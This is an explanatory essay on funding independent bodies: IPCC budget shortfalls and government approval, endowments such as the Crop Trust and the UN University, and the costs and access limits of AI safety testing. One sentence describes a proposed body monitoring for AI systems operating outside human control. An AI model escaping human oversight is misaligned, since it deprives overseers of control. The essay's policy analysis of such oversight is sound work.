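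The IPCC doesn't pay its authors, so those with university salaries have some protection from its donors. But some authors and support staff work for governments. In February 2025 the US government kept its officials from attending an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, and NASA ended a contract for staff supporting the working group on cutting emissions. The balance in the IPCC's trust fund could not prevent either decision.

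In 2025 the trust fund spent 6.9 million Swiss francs and received 3.8 million, according to preliminary figures that the IPCC (2026) gave its members. Its reserves fell from 17.8 million to 14.7 million. At that rate, about 260,000 francs a month, the reserves would last 57 months.

However, the most expensive years of the assessment are still ahead. The IPCC expected to spend 8.8 million in 2026 and 9.8 million in 2027. At the 2026 rate, with gifts still at 3.8 million, the reserves would last 35 months. The IPCC also wants to keep 5 million for an orderly closure, which reduces that to 23 months. Its own year-by-year projection is close to this, with reserves falling below 5 million in the second half of 2027 and running out by the end of 2028, a year before the assessment is due to finish.

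The secretariat worked out what would happen under three levels of spending (in millions of Swiss francs):

| Plan for 2026–29 | Total spending | Yearly gifts needed to keep 5 in reserve | Reserves at the end of 2029 if gifts stay at 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As budgeted | 32.9 | 5.8 | None |
| Significant cuts | 26.2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Severe cuts | 17.4 | 1.9 | 12.5 |

With severe cuts, the IPCC could operate on half of what it received in 2025, but it would have to hold every meeting online from 2027 and stop translating its reports. Delegates with poor internet connections would find it harder to take part, and people who don't read English would find the reports harder to use. A shortage of money would probably change who shapes and reads the IPCC's work before it forced the panel to close.

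Voluntary contributions have since fallen further behind. In April 2026 the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, thought there was enough money to complete the assessment except in the worst cases, and said he had no "existential angst", according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. The Pacific news agency PINA reported that in June the IPCC had received only 19 per cent of its approved 2026 budget. By the autumn Skea was warning that contributions of 3.5 million might not be enough to finish the reports, according to Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning*.

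### American cuts and the donors who replaced them

The United States has stopped funding the IPCC twice. After the first Trump administration ended its contributions in 2017, European donors gave far more. The IPCC's records show that France's contribution rose from about 175,000 francs in 2017 to 5.5 million in 2018. Denmark gave 1.5 million after giving nothing for three years. The European Union more than doubled its contribution in 2018 and nearly doubled it again in 2019.

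France then gave nothing until 2023, so its payment in 2018 amounted to about 1.1 million a year for five years. No later French government could withhold that money, and no parliament had to approve it again. The money also lasted until after the Biden administration took office in 2021 and resumed American funding. Money paid in advance is about the best protection a small body can have against a hostile government that lasts four years.

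Under Biden, the United States gave the IPCC an average of $1.7 million a year. The IPCC's accounts for the first half of 2025 list no American payment. On 7 January 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum withdrawing the United States from the IPCC and 65 other organisations, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* notes that, for UN bodies, withdrawal means the United States stops taking part or paying. Unlike the WHO, the IPCC had no notice period to rely on and no unpaid dues to claim.

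The American exit explains only part of the IPCC's shortfall. The lost money was worth about 1.5 million francs a year at the exchange rates of the time. Even with it, gifts in 2025 would have totalled 5.3 million, less than the 5.8 million a year that the IPCC needs. The European Union's gift fell by even more, from 3.1 million in 2023 to about 40,000 in 2024. This may reflect the timing of grants rather than a loss of interest, since the EU has often given a lot one year and little the next. Japan gave less, but the IPCC could plan around its gifts because they were 243,000 francs every year from 2020 to 2024.

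This time, no donor gave as much as France had. Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden gave money for the support unit in Malaysia, which serves the working group on cutting emissions. With American gifts from 2023 and 2024, their contributions came to about 900,000 francs, but the donors earmarked the money for the unit, so it couldn't fill the general gap. The WMO also stopped providing some administrative services free of charge, which added 300,000 francs a year to the trust fund's costs.

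The IPCC has asked its members for multi-year pledges. Even a modest pledge would help it plan meetings and select authors for an assessment that lasts several years. But the members' dispute over the 2027 budget nearly made the size of the IPCC's reserves irrelevant.

### Reserves that the IPCC nearly could not spend

By October 2026 the IPCC still had millions in its reserves but no approved budget for 2027. Its members decide by consensus where possible, so a few governments can block spending whether or not they contribute.

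Countries disagreed about when to publish the three main parts of the assessment. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries wanted all three in 2028, in time for a UN review of progress on the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and others preferred to publish the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions in 2029. Neither side had compromised at a meeting in Bangkok in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026). At the October meeting in Addis Ababa, India, Iraq, Syria, Burkina Faso and Tunisia opposed discussing the budget before the timetable. Skea suspended the session without agreement on either, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) described a "serious funding crisis".

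The members approved a 2027 budget early on 4 December, less than a month before the old one ran out, and postponed talks on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. The compromise also left funding for some key report meetings undecided, according to UA.News' *Климатическая группа ООН отложила финансирование ключевых встреч*, citing Climate Home News. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on climate science, said work could continue only "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

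Donors had little to do with this pressure. Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* lists China and Kenya among the countries that resisted the earlier timetable. China gave the IPCC about 18,000 francs in 2024, and Kenya has given nothing since 2015. Neither needed to threaten to withdraw money, because consensus rules gave the objecting governments leverage over money others had contributed.

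Both sides appeal to the quality of the science. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, sets out two reasons for waiting: the IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025, so they would have less than three years, and fitting their work to a political event would politicise it. The countries that prefer 2029 also invoke the IPCC's independence, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time*, while the least developed countries reply that delay would keep the best evidence out of the 2028 review.

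Authors may well need the extra time. But several of the governments asking for it produce a lot of oil, gas or coal, and would face less pressure in 2028 without a new report on cutting emissions. Either motive would lead to the same vote, so it is impossible to tell from the vote which one matters more. Delaying the budget until the timetable is settled is harder to justify on grounds of rigour, because scientists can't work more carefully if the meetings they need aren't funded.

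### Line-by-line approval

Governments also have a direct say in the text. Scientists write the long reports, which governments accept as a whole, but delegates approve each report's short summary for policymakers line by line, in a meeting that usually lasts about a week. Any government may ask for a change to a sentence. The authors can reject wording that contradicts the underlying report, but they can't keep a true sentence in the summary if governments will not agree to it.

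In 2014, for example, delegates removed a summary's comparisons of emissions between country income groups. Some governments feared that these groupings would affect how climate negotiations divided responsibility. The information stayed in the full report, which far fewer ministers read.

Governments also approve the outlines that authors must follow. In 2025 Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, an IPCC vice-chair, complained that delegates had challenged, replaced or deleted terms such as "fossil fuels" and "Paris Agreement" in the working documents, according to Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025). This pressure comes before the scientists write anything, so it affects their choice of questions more than their findings.

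Line-by-line approval makes a summary's findings harder for governments to reject later. Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026) explains that once governments have approved a summary, its findings count as facts that all of them recognise. Saudi Arabia, for example, can't easily dismiss a sentence that its own delegates accepted. A panel of scientists working alone might write a blunter summary that governments would find easier to ignore.

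Government delegates would still argue over the wording of IPCC summaries if members replaced all voluntary contributions with compulsory dues or built a larger reserve. To reduce pressure from delegates, members would have to change the approval rules, perhaps by letting authors publish a disputed sentence with a note of which governments objected. The summaries might then lose some of the government agreement that makes them useful.

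### The case against long commitments

Guaranteed income can protect a badly run body as well as an honest one. Defenders of yearly funding votes can point to the Superconducting Super Collider, which Congress stopped funding after its cost got out of control. If the money had been guaranteed for ten years, taxpayers might have lost far more than $2 billion.

CERN had a similar problem in 2001, when it announced that the LHC's accelerator would cost about 480 million francs more than planned. Its members commissioned an outside review and demanded tighter control of spending, but they kept paying. This was slower than cancelling the project and may have allowed some waste to continue, but it let the members deal with bad management without putting the whole laboratory at risk. A funder can make the same distinction in a long grant by allowing cuts for fraud or missed deadlines but not for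 the content of a finding.

A long commitment can also lock in a budget that is too low. In 1994, CERN's members agreed to dues for the LHC that would rise more slowly than prices. CERN could predict its income well, but knew that it would buy less each year. Even if donors bound themselves to give the IPCC 3.8 million francs a year, its budgeted work would exhaust the reserves by the end of 2028. Donors could avoid this by linking their payments to inflation and to the work members have approved. For the IPCC's current assessment, that would mean at least 5.8 million francs a year until 2029.

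## Endowments and earned income

A donor pays into an endowment only once, whereas even a ten-year commitment comes up for renewal. The main difficulty with an endowment is the amount of capital it requires.

### How much capital a body needs

If an endowment is to last indefinitely, it must earn enough each year to pay for that year's work and to grow as fast as the body's spending:

capital needed = first-year spending / (rate of return − growth of spending)

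A body that spends $100 million a year needs an endowment of $2.5 billion ($100 million / 0.04) to fund itself indefinitely, if its investments earn 4 per cent a year after inflation and its spending rises only with prices.

Suppose that a body spends $100 million in the first year and raises its spending by 2 per cent a year, and that its fund earns 5 per cent a year before inflation. The body needs a fund of $100 million / (0.05 − 0.02), or about $3.3 billion. In the first year the fund earns $167 million. The body spends $100 million of this, and the remaining $67 million increases the capital by 2 per cent, enough to support the next year's larger budget. If prices also rise by 2 per cent a year, the real return is only about 3 per cent, so the fund has to be larger than one that earns 5 per cent after inflation.

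Mixing real and nominal figures can leave an endowment too small. A planner who divides $100 million by the nominal 5 per cent return, ignoring rising costs, gets $2 billion. If spending grows at 2 per cent a year, that fund runs out after about 32 years.

An endowment can fund a body indefinitely only if its return exceeds the growth of the body's spending. If costs rise by 10 per cent a year, as the cost of testing AI systems may, a fund earning 5 per cent will eventually run out.

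Investment returns vary from year to year, so most endowed bodies spend a fixed percentage of the fund's average value over several years. If a $2.5 billion fund with a 4 per cent spending rule loses 16 per cent of its value, its payout falls from $100 million to $84 million when the rule uses only the latest value. With a three-year average, the payout first falls to about $95 million, and the rest of the cut follows over the next two years unless the fund recovers.

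### The United Nations University

The UN founded the United Nations University in 1974 as a group of research institutes, of which there are now 13. It gets no money from the UN's regular budget. Japan, which hosts the headquarters, gave the first $100 million to the university's endowment, and other host governments endowed particular institutes. The UN secretary-general is legally responsible for the endowment. He and the head of UNESCO appoint the 12 ordinary members of the university's Council, which approves the budget. These members do not represent their governments.

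The endowment should supply $35.9 million in 2026–27, or 30 per cent of a $118.3 million budget, according to the United Nations University's *UNU Work Programme and Budget Estimates for the Biennium 2026-2027* (2025). The true share will probably be lower, because the budget counts only gifts that donors have already confirmed. In 2022–23 the endowment provided 21 per cent of actual income. Some institutes depend on it far more than others (in millions of dollars, for 2026–27):

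| Institute | Endowment income | Total budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital technology, Macau | 4.3 | 5.8 | 75% |
| Global health, Kuala Lumpur | 4.0 | 6.2 | 64% |
| Development economics, Helsinki | 5.3 | 19.7 | 27% |
| Environment and human security, Bonn | 0.2 | 12.0 | 2% |
| Water, Richmond Hill, Canada | 0 | 8.8 | 0% |

The differences arise because each institute receives returns in proportion to the capital invested for it. A host government's gift therefore works like a permanent earmark. The university considers the institutes without large endowments more vulnerable to changes in what donors want, and its Council has urged caution about opening more of them.

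The university limits withdrawals to 5 per cent of the fund's average value over five years and currently plans to take 4.5 per cent. Its payout rose from $27.5 million in 2020–21 to $32.9 million in 2022–23, even though shares and bonds both fell steeply in 2022. New capital may explain part of the increase. At 4.5 per cent, the present payout implies a fund of about $400 million, and paying for the whole budget would take about $1.3 billion.

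President Trump's memorandum of January 2026, which took the United States out of the IPCC, also named the UN University, which had no American dues to lose. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the university says its academic freedom allows it to do "sensitive research", but most of its work concerns development and the environment, and its endowment has not yet had to protect a finding that a powerful government wanted to suppress. The endowment also can't protect the university from the UN itself, whose current reform programme could still change the university's structure.

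### The Crop Trust

The Crop Trust, an international organisation founded in 2004 and now based in Bonn, pays gene banks to preserve seeds and helps fund the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Arctic. Its endowment had received $302.3 million by June 2026. Germany gave $83.2 million and the United States $81.5 million, together more than half of the total (Crop Trust, 2026).

Donors kept some control over the Crop Trust. Under its *Constitution of the Global Crop Diversity Trust* (2014), a Donors' Council appoints four board members. The governing body of an international treaty on plant genetic resources appoints another four and provides overall policy guidance. The board can add two more members, and the executive director also has a vote. Changing the constitution takes three-quarters of the votes, so when all 11 seats are filled, the donors' four appointees can block a change if they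 vote together.

The Crop Trust spent $21.2 million in 2025, and its endowment paid for $10.0 million of that, or 47 per cent, according to the trust's *2025 Financial Statements*. Grants for particular projects covered most of the rest. The trust may normally withdraw up to 4 per cent of the endowment's average value over three years, but it took only 3.3 per cent.

The Crop Trust's *Finance and Investments* reports that the trust's endowment fund lost 16.3 per cent in 2022. The trust still expanded its long-term support for seed collections that year. The fund then returned 10.5, 7.3 and 14.3 per cent in the next three years, for a total gain of about 13 per cent over the four years. American consumer prices rose by about 16 per cent over the same period, so the fund lost a little purchasing power even before withdrawals. The trust aims for a real return of 4 per cent a year over ten years.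 The trust can survive four poor years, but a body that had promised to spend the full 4 per cent each year would have been using up its capital.

### The IMF's gold

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble and normally pays its staff from the interest. In the mid-2000s few countries needed to borrow, and Brazil and Argentina repaid their loans early. This left the IMF with a deficit, and in 2008 it decided to cut several hundred posts. A committee chaired by the central banker Andrew Crockett had proposed selling some of the IMF's gold to create an endowment. The IMF sold 403 tonnes in 2009 and 2010 and set aside profits then worth almost $7 billion for the endowment.

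The IMF funded its endowment by selling gold it already owned, so no government had to provide new money. But the sale needed 85 per cent of members' votes, and the United States had about 17 per cent, enough for a veto. American law required Congress to approve the sale before the US representative could support it. The IMF's Executive Board, whose directors represent the member states, sets the endowment's investment rules.

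The IMF originally aimed for a 3 per cent real return on its endowment. A payout at that rate would have been about $200 million a year. That is 13 per cent of today's administrative budget of roughly $1.5 billion, so lending still has to pay for most of the IMF's work. The endowment lost value in the 2022 slump, but the IMF had plenty of interest income that year. Financial crises that hurt its investments also tend to bring it more borrowers.

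### Patent fees and interest

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, gets about 95 per cent of its income from fees. An inventor can use one international application through WIPO to seek patents in more than 150 countries. National and regional patent offices decide whether to grant the patents, so WIPO does not earn more by being lenient to applicants. A body that charges companies for assessing their products has a harder conflict of interest to manage.

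WIPO's income is about 500 million Swiss francs a year, of which the United States pays about 1.1 million in dues. If the United States withheld its dues, WIPO would lose less than a day's income. American and Chinese applicants file nearly half of all international patent applications, so either government could do real damage by leaving the patent treaty. But leaving would also take a useful service away from its own companies, which makes the threat less believable.

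The World Bank borrows by selling bonds and lends the money to governments at a slightly higher rate. It can borrow cheaply partly because its members have promised extra capital if it can't repay its debts, so its interest income still relies on their backing. The Bank's fund for the poorest countries also needs new donations every three years.

A body that earns interest on its loans depends on its borrowers. In recent years Argentina has owed about a third of all outstanding IMF credit, so the IMF has reason to be careful about announcing that its largest borrower can't repay.

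### Control without dues

Bodies that earn their own money can criticise large members. In September 2022 the IMF publicly urged Britain, one of its largest shareholders, to reconsider a package of tax cuts. It has also repeatedly criticised American budget deficits. IMF members pay no annual dues, so neither country could withhold them in response.

In 2011 the IMF's internal evaluation office found that, before the 2008 financial crisis, staff had been reluctant to challenge officials in large advanced economies, and that some doubted their managers would support them if they did. The office also blamed groupthink, which is unrelated to funding. These countries were not borrowing from the IMF and could not cut its income, so financial independence had not been enough to make its staff candid.

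Votes and appointments give large members other ways to influence these bodies. The United States still has enough votes at the IMF to block any decision that requires an 85 per cent majority. By convention, the head of the IMF has always been European and the president of the World Bank an American citizen. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found that countries were more likely to get IMF loans while they held temporary seats on the UN Security Council. The researchers suspect that major shareholders were using the loans to buy votes on the Council. Some regions fill their seats largely by taking turns, so the countries' need for money is less likely to explain the pattern.

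A self-financing body may also have to ask its members for capital. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale reported that World Bank staff had changed data to improve China's position in the Bank's 2018 ranking of business conditions, after pressure from senior managers. When the data were changed, the Bank was asking its members, including China, for a capital increase. Kristalina Georgieva, one of the managers the report criticised, denied any wrongdoing. If WilmerHale was right, the Bank altered a finding to please a shareholder even though it earned its own running costs.

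At the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each member has one vote in the assembly, governments compete over who leads the agency. In 2020 the United States campaigned against a Chinese candidate for director-general, and a committee of member states nominated Daren Tang of Singapore instead, by 55 votes to 28. Some committee members may have preferred Tang regardless of the campaign. The American campaign didn't depend on dues, which were too small to matter.

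### What members lose when a body pays for itself

Members can't correct a body by cutting its budget if it doesn't need their money. In 2012, WIPO did not let its staff testify when members of the US Congress were investigating its shipments of computers to North Korea and Iran. Withholding American dues would have put almost no pressure on the agency. IARC, the WHO's cancer agency, later declined to send a witness to Congress to discuss its glyphosate finding. Freedom to refuse such requests can protect a scientific judgement, but it can also hide bad management.

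Members of the World Bank have sometimes used their financial power well. In 1993 American legislators made their support for the Bank's fund for the poorest countries conditional on better ways for outsiders to hold the Bank to account. That year the Bank created an Inspection Panel to hear complaints from people its projects had harmed. The legislators had leverage because the fund could not pay for itself.

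An endowment also gives power to whoever chooses its trustees. The Crop Trust (2026) announced two new board members whom the Donors' Council had appointed. One is an executive of an Indian hybrid seed company, and the other used to run the Dutch seed industry's association. They know the subject well, and nothing suggests they have misused their positions. But an industry might find it easier to place sympathetic people on a small board than to persuade a large assembly of governments. Investments can also create conflicts of interest, because an endowment that holds an ordinary share index fund owns part of many large companies, possibly including some that the body is supposed to assess.

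Donors can attach conditions to the capital they give. In 2024 Germany's development bank gave the Crop Trust $21 million for its endowment, but only to preserve crops in African gene banks. If the trust dissolves, its unspent endowment goes back to the original donors unless they agree to pass it to a similar organisation. This gives them a financial interest in whether the trust survives, but they can't dissolve it by themselves, so they have much less leverage than funders who can threaten each year to stop paying.

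The Crop Trust's constitution gives members a way to correct mistakes without cutting the trust's income. The board must commission an outside review every three to five years, and either the donors or the treaty body can demand an extra one. The board can then replace the executive director. This protects the trust from a single angry donor, but it corrects mistakes only if the trustees are willing to act on criticism.

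### Why governments prefer to pay every year

A government that replaces a yearly grant of $100 million with a $2.5 billion endowment pays 25 years of grants at once. The long-term cost may be no higher. If the government borrows the capital at the rate the endowment earns, its interest payments equal the grant it no longer has to make. But the government gives up the option to stop paying. A minister must also defend the whole expense now, though later governments will get much of the credit.

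Even the Crop Trust, which exists to build an endowment, has received more money for projects than for its endowment. By June 2026, donors had given it $360.1 million for projects, including $86.0 million from Norway, which had given $33.8 million for the endowment. New gifts to the endowment reached a record $37.7 million in 2024 and fell to $57,000 in 2025. The endowment stood at $398 million at the end of 2025 and would have to grow by about 16 per cent a year, after withdrawals, to reach the trust's target of $850 million by 2030.

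Some donors continue to monitor how a body spends the returns on their endowment gifts. According to the Crop Trust's *Minutes of the 28th Meeting of the Donors' Council* (2023), several council members questioned how much endowment money was going to the trust's secretariat, including its fundraising. The executive director replied that most of the money went to gene banks and that fundraising was necessary to build the endowment. Such questions are legitimate, but they show that donors retain influence after making a permanent gift if the body hopes for another.

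In 2017, Germany's development bank also lent the trust 50 million euros for 15 years at a low interest rate, so that the trust could invest the money and keep any profit. The trust decided to repay the loan early, in 2026, and added $5.5 million in gains to its endowment. A loan is easier for a government to justify because the government gets the money back, but this one produced little permanent capital.

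Governments also have a good reason to avoid endowments, because annual funding lets them move the money if a problem disappears or a rival organisation may do the work better. This argument is weaker for a small body whose work will clearly last for decades. At a real return of 4 per cent, an endowment of 145 million Swiss francs could give the IPCC the 5.8 million a year that its current assessment requires, adjusted for inflation. That is about 26 times France's gift in 2018.

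## What AI safety bodies have to pay for

The IPCC could run on a fairly small endowment because its authors work unpaid and assess research that others have already funded. A body that reviewed published evidence on AI risks could cost just as little. Testing AI models costs far more. It requires specialists, computing power and model access (permission and the technical means to test a developer's model, sometimes before release).

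### Illustrative budgets

An evidence panel summarises published research. A testing institute runs its own experiments on advanced models, like the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. An inspectorate, which doesn't yet exist for AI, would check across borders whether companies and states were keeping to agreed limits, for instance by visiting data centres. The budgets below are illustrative and do not describe real bodies (in millions of dollars a year):

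| | Evidence panel | Testing institute | Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3.0 | 30 | 60 |
| Computing | 0.1 | 15 | 20 |
| Security | 0.1 | 4 | 20 |
| Travel | 0.8 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 4.0 | 50 | 110 |

The panel has 20 staff, who cost $150,000 each with overheads, and it pays travel costs for 50 unpaid experts to make four trips a year. The institute employs 150 people at $200,000 each and spends $750,000 on computing for each of 20 models. The inspectorate employs 300 people, also at $200,000 each, and sends teams of four on 400 visits. Its security budget has to cover tamper-proof equipment as well as vetting and protected premises.

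Existing bodies spend roughly comparable amounts. The IPCC spent 6.9 million Swiss francs in 2025, and the OPCW's annual budget is €83 million. FedScoop reports that the US government's testing centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, and that the congressman sponsoring a bill to double this thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million a year.

An international body with no right to enter sites could cost less than the inspectorate. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Signals in the Noise* that would look for AI systems operating outside human control, largely by using public information. They suggest $50 million for its first two to three years, or about $17 million to $25 million a year.

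If computing costs tripled and nothing else changed, the panel's budget would rise by 5 per cent, the inspectorate's by 36 per cent and the institute's by 60 per cent. A panel could therefore wait a year or two for its funders to respond, but an institute would have to cut its testing.

### Competing with AI companies for staff

The EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, has advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which staff pay little tax. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages.

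Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds an allowance to normal civil service pay. An undated AISI advert, *Research Scientist*, offers £85,000 to £95,000 at one level, of which £42,495 is base salary. The allowance doubles the ordinary pay but still leaves a large gap.

More money may not close the gap. *Building AI surge capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) argues that the US government couldn't afford to hire hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries, and that its pay ceilings would probably prevent it from doing so anyway. The UN has a similar constraint because it bases its professional salaries on those of the best-paid national civil service. If the testing institute in the table could pay 50 of its 150 people $1 million each, its budget would rise from $50 million to $90 million.

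Vetting further reduces the number of candidates. According to AISI, Security Clearance usually requires at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the more demanding Developed Vetting usually requires ten, though some roles need neither. An international body would have to hire people whom many governments trust with companies' secrets. If it relied on one government's vetting, that government could influence whom it hired.

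Low pay might also affect findings, since a tester who hopes to join an AI company later has a reason not to annoy it, though nobody has shown that the prospect of a company job has softened an institute's report. People also leave companies for safety bodies. One of the first recruits to the EU AI Office's safety unit came from Google, and some specialists accept lower pay because they care about the work.

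### The price of a test

Advanced models increasingly work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps, such as reading files and running programs. Each attempt uses a lot of computing power. The tests in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks).

One attempt at each task is often not enough. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes agents whose success rate fell from 60 per cent on a single try to 25 per cent when they had to succeed on all eight tries. Running the $40,000 set of tests eight times would cost about $320,000. Safety testers may need many more repeats. If an agent does something dangerous in one attempt out of 50, a tester needs about 150 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

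Tests by the research group Epoch AI showed how much results can depend on the tester's budget. Epoch gave five models 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with one attempt and $300 for each problem. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, usually with more money, and it solved another three. Every solution to those three cost more than $300, so Astra would not have solved them within the standard budget.

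The standard run cost about $20,000, while all the attempts with Astra together cost more than $220,000. The successful attempts cost about $5,000 at most, so nearly all the money went to failed ones. A tester can't avoid this expense, because nobody knows beforehand which attempts will succeed. Epoch stresses that the extra attempts were unsystematic, but they show that a model may seem unable to do a task only because the tester stopped paying for more attempts.

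Testers often increase spending until a model's score stops improving. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, points out that this method gives no clear answer if the score never levels off. An institute then has to choose a spending limit, so its findings depend partly on how much money its funders provide.

Testing AI models at a fixed level of performance can become cheaper while testing the best models becomes more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined model prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with results on tests of science, mathematics and programming. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, while the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of three to 18 a year. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score requires a hundred times as much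 of it, setting a new record costs ten times as much.

These rates are uncertain. The estimate of how fast the price of a fixed programming score is falling uses only 13 prices, and its margin of error includes no fall at all. The estimate of the steep rise in testing costs uses only five to seven record-holding models for each test. The average cost of the programming test across all models stayed roughly constant, so the steep rise applies to testing the best models, and it may not last.

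An institute that waits for a new AI capability to become cheaper before testing it will learn about any danger too late. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, argued that a new capability soon becomes cheap enough for many people to use, so institutes have to test it while it is still expensive. He estimated that thorough and timely testing would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

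Some shortcuts save money on testing. According to Hugging Face, researchers can shrink tests with fixed questions by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, but the reduction for agents is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a method that predicts how an agent's attempt will end and stops it early. On three benchmarks, this reduced computation while largely preserving success rates and rankings. However, safety testers need more than a ranking, and an agent might do something dangerous in the steps that the method skips.

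### Budgets that fall behind

The endowment formula divides first-year spending by the rate of return minus the growth rate of spending. If an institute spends $2 million on testing in its first year and that cost triples every year, the growth rate is 200 per cent. With a return of 5 per cent, the formula divides by 0.05 − 2, which is negative, so no endowment is large enough. A fund of $100 million, 50 times the first year's spending, would run out in the fifth year.

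The result reverses if the institute keeps testing for the same capability. If the price of a test falls to a fifth of its previous level each year and the amount of testing stays the same, spending falls by 80 per cent a year. The institute then needs capital of $2 million / (0.05 + 0.80), or about $2.4 million. It could also increase its testing up to fivefold each year without raising its annual spending. An endowment could therefore pay for checking every new model for one known danger, such as help with making a particular toxin, but not for an open-ended search for what the best models can do. Salaries would need separate funding, since they don't fall with the price of computing.

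Ordinary budgets have a milder version of the same problem. The UN sets its regular budget for one year and the WHO for two. If an institute fixed a two-year testing budget six months before the period began, and the cost of testing the best models tripled every year, those tests would cost about five times as much as planned by the middle of the period.

Tests can go out of date within a budget period too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all 68 Erdős problems in its test were unsolved in August 2026, and that people or AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October, many in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Future models may learn the published solutions during training. Epoch can leave those problems out and compare models on the rest, but an institute that had put the test in a two-year plan would have lost a quarter of it in about two months.

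An institute could keep part of its budget unallocated, as the WHO does with its contingency fund for outbreaks. Its funders would have to approve the money without knowing which models the institute would test.

### Access that money can't buy

AI companies control access to their unreleased models and can attach conditions to it, much as a donor earmarks a grant. The company chooses which model and version an institute may test, for how long, and with how much information about the model's inner workings. It can also withhold its next model without breaking any agreement. Access can create even more dependence than an earmarked grant, because another donor can replace lost money but no other company can supply the same model.

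Bollinger and colleagues note that developers let the British institute test models before release because they trust it, and that no law requires them to cooperate. With an endowment of $1 billion, the institute would be safe from ministers who might punish it by cutting its budget, but a company that disliked its last report could still give it three days with the next model instead of three weeks. The next report would then be weaker even though the institute's income had not changed, and readers might never learn the reason.

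Companies have reasons to cooperate, since they get expert testing and a better reputation. This gives a respected institute some bargaining power, though it probably has the least when it is about to publish something damaging.

Money protects testers' independence once a model is on sale, because they can pay for access like any other customer, although the company could still close their account. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, testers can run it on their own computers and the developer cannot stop them. But these tests happen after the company has decided to release the model.

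Cash can also replace some company support. Bollinger and colleagues warn that a body can't properly assess companies if it depends on their computing power, so it should buy or rent its own. They also want written agreements that stop companies from using access or seconded staff to influence what the body studies and publishes. Such an agreement can protect a report on this year's model, but the company can still withhold its next model unless the agreement covers future models too.

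A legal right of access would make access more like compulsory dues than a voluntary gift. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, in order to evaluate it. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover on companies that refuse. The company no longer decides whether an evaluation takes place, but it still knows the model far better than the evaluators do and can dispute how much they need to see. The Act regulates models on the EU market, so it is less useful for models that companies have not yet released.

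The office that would carry out these evaluations has struggled to hire. IFP, an American think tank, argues that a government team needs a mandate, access and technical skill, because companies keep secret much of what they know about their best models. An international body would also need the consent of the companies' home governments, which could refuse or attach conditions.

### Project grants and standing capacity

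Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, argue that project grants can pay for a good single evaluation but can't sustain an organisation that has to test models again whenever they change. They examined twelve projects on AI in Africa, all of which relied on temporary resources. The team behind IrokoBench, a test in African languages, had to combine computing credits from five sources, each with its own application and time limit. The team behind Uhura, another test, evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic with the help of free credits from OpenAI.

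Two projects were highly independent. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a foundation grant to buy about 20 hours of time on advanced chips. The South African team behind SAfriSenti mostly used its institution's hardware and relied on volunteers to label data. Both controlled their designs and published freely, but neither had documented funding for computing beyond the current project.

Kenya's AI safety institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no documented computing of its own. In a joint exercise by several institutes in 2025, it wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but according to the published reports, the institute leading that work ran them. Kiswahili was among the languages for which the automated scoring was least reliable. Kenya's staff were well placed to check the Kiswahili results, but they didn't control the scoring tools.

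A lack of money doesn't explain all of this. Canada is rich, yet the reports don't show it running models in any of the three joint exercises either. It may have preferred other tasks. A Barcelona team tested AI on ultrasound scans from five African countries with a single consumer graphics card, so a lack of expensive hardware didn't keep the African hospitals from doing the analysis.

The study only partly supports its argument about grants. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators who control their own equipment will tend to score higher simply because the study's definition of independence includes the ability to repeat tests. They also had no comparison group of similar projects with long-term core funding. Still, a team whose computing credits have expired can't test next year's model.

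### Nuclear inspectors and particle physicists

Like AI safety bodies, nuclear inspectors and particle physicists need costly equipment and scarce staff. CERN spends more than 20 times as much as the testing institute in the table, and its members have paid for decades. But CERN differs from AI safety bodies in that it owns its accelerator, can plan its costs years ahead, and doesn't need a company's permission to run its experiments.

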